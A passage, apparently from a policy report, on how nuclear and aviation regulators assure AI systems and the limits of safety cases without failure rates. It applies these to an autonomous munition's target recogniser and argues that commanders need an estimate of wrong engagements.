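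Nuclear regulators have mainly issued principles for AI, whereas aviation has at least a graded route towards approval. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's strategic plan sorts uses of AI by how much of the decision the machine makes, from offering insight to full autonomy. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, call the plan the most significant guidance in the field and find that regulators have taken few concrete measures. The American, British and Canadian regulators have also issued joint principles, which Abeywickrama and colleagues describe as promoting modularity, secure design and continuous oversight.

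Verma and Williams note that regulators often rely on human oversight to make up for what they cannot verify. Plant workers have long been essential to nuclear safety, and AI can add to their workload as well as reduce it. Where regulators rely on those workers to oversee AI, the experiments on deference are evidence about reactor safety.

### A safety case without a number

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and cars use them. The argument does not always need a probability for every part. Lohn notes that the Pentagon's general system safety standard describes the failure probability of a single software function as difficult to determine, and that the aviation software standard does not treat software errors like random hardware failures.

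For the munition with a learned target recogniser, such a case could make several claims without a failure rate for the network. Engineers could argue that the munition will not attack outside its boundary, after its time limit or more than a set number of times, and support each claim with the design of the monitor. They could also show which kinds of object they tested the recogniser on and name the person who accepted the remaining risk, but none of this would show that the munition's next attack will be on the right target.

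Verma and Williams found few published safety cases for AI in such industries, and those concerned hypothetical systems. They expect the method to have trouble providing the certainty that nuclear uses require. Bloomfield also warns of what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a complex system until asked to explain it step by step. He traces safety cases to a principle of British nuclear regulation that decision-makers should understand a risk before accepting it.

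For a commander, that understanding has to include a rough estimate of the number of wrong engagements. The examples in the table range from 0.05 to 10 per mission with the same network, so a commander given a case without the estimate would have to accept a risk without knowing where in that range it fell.
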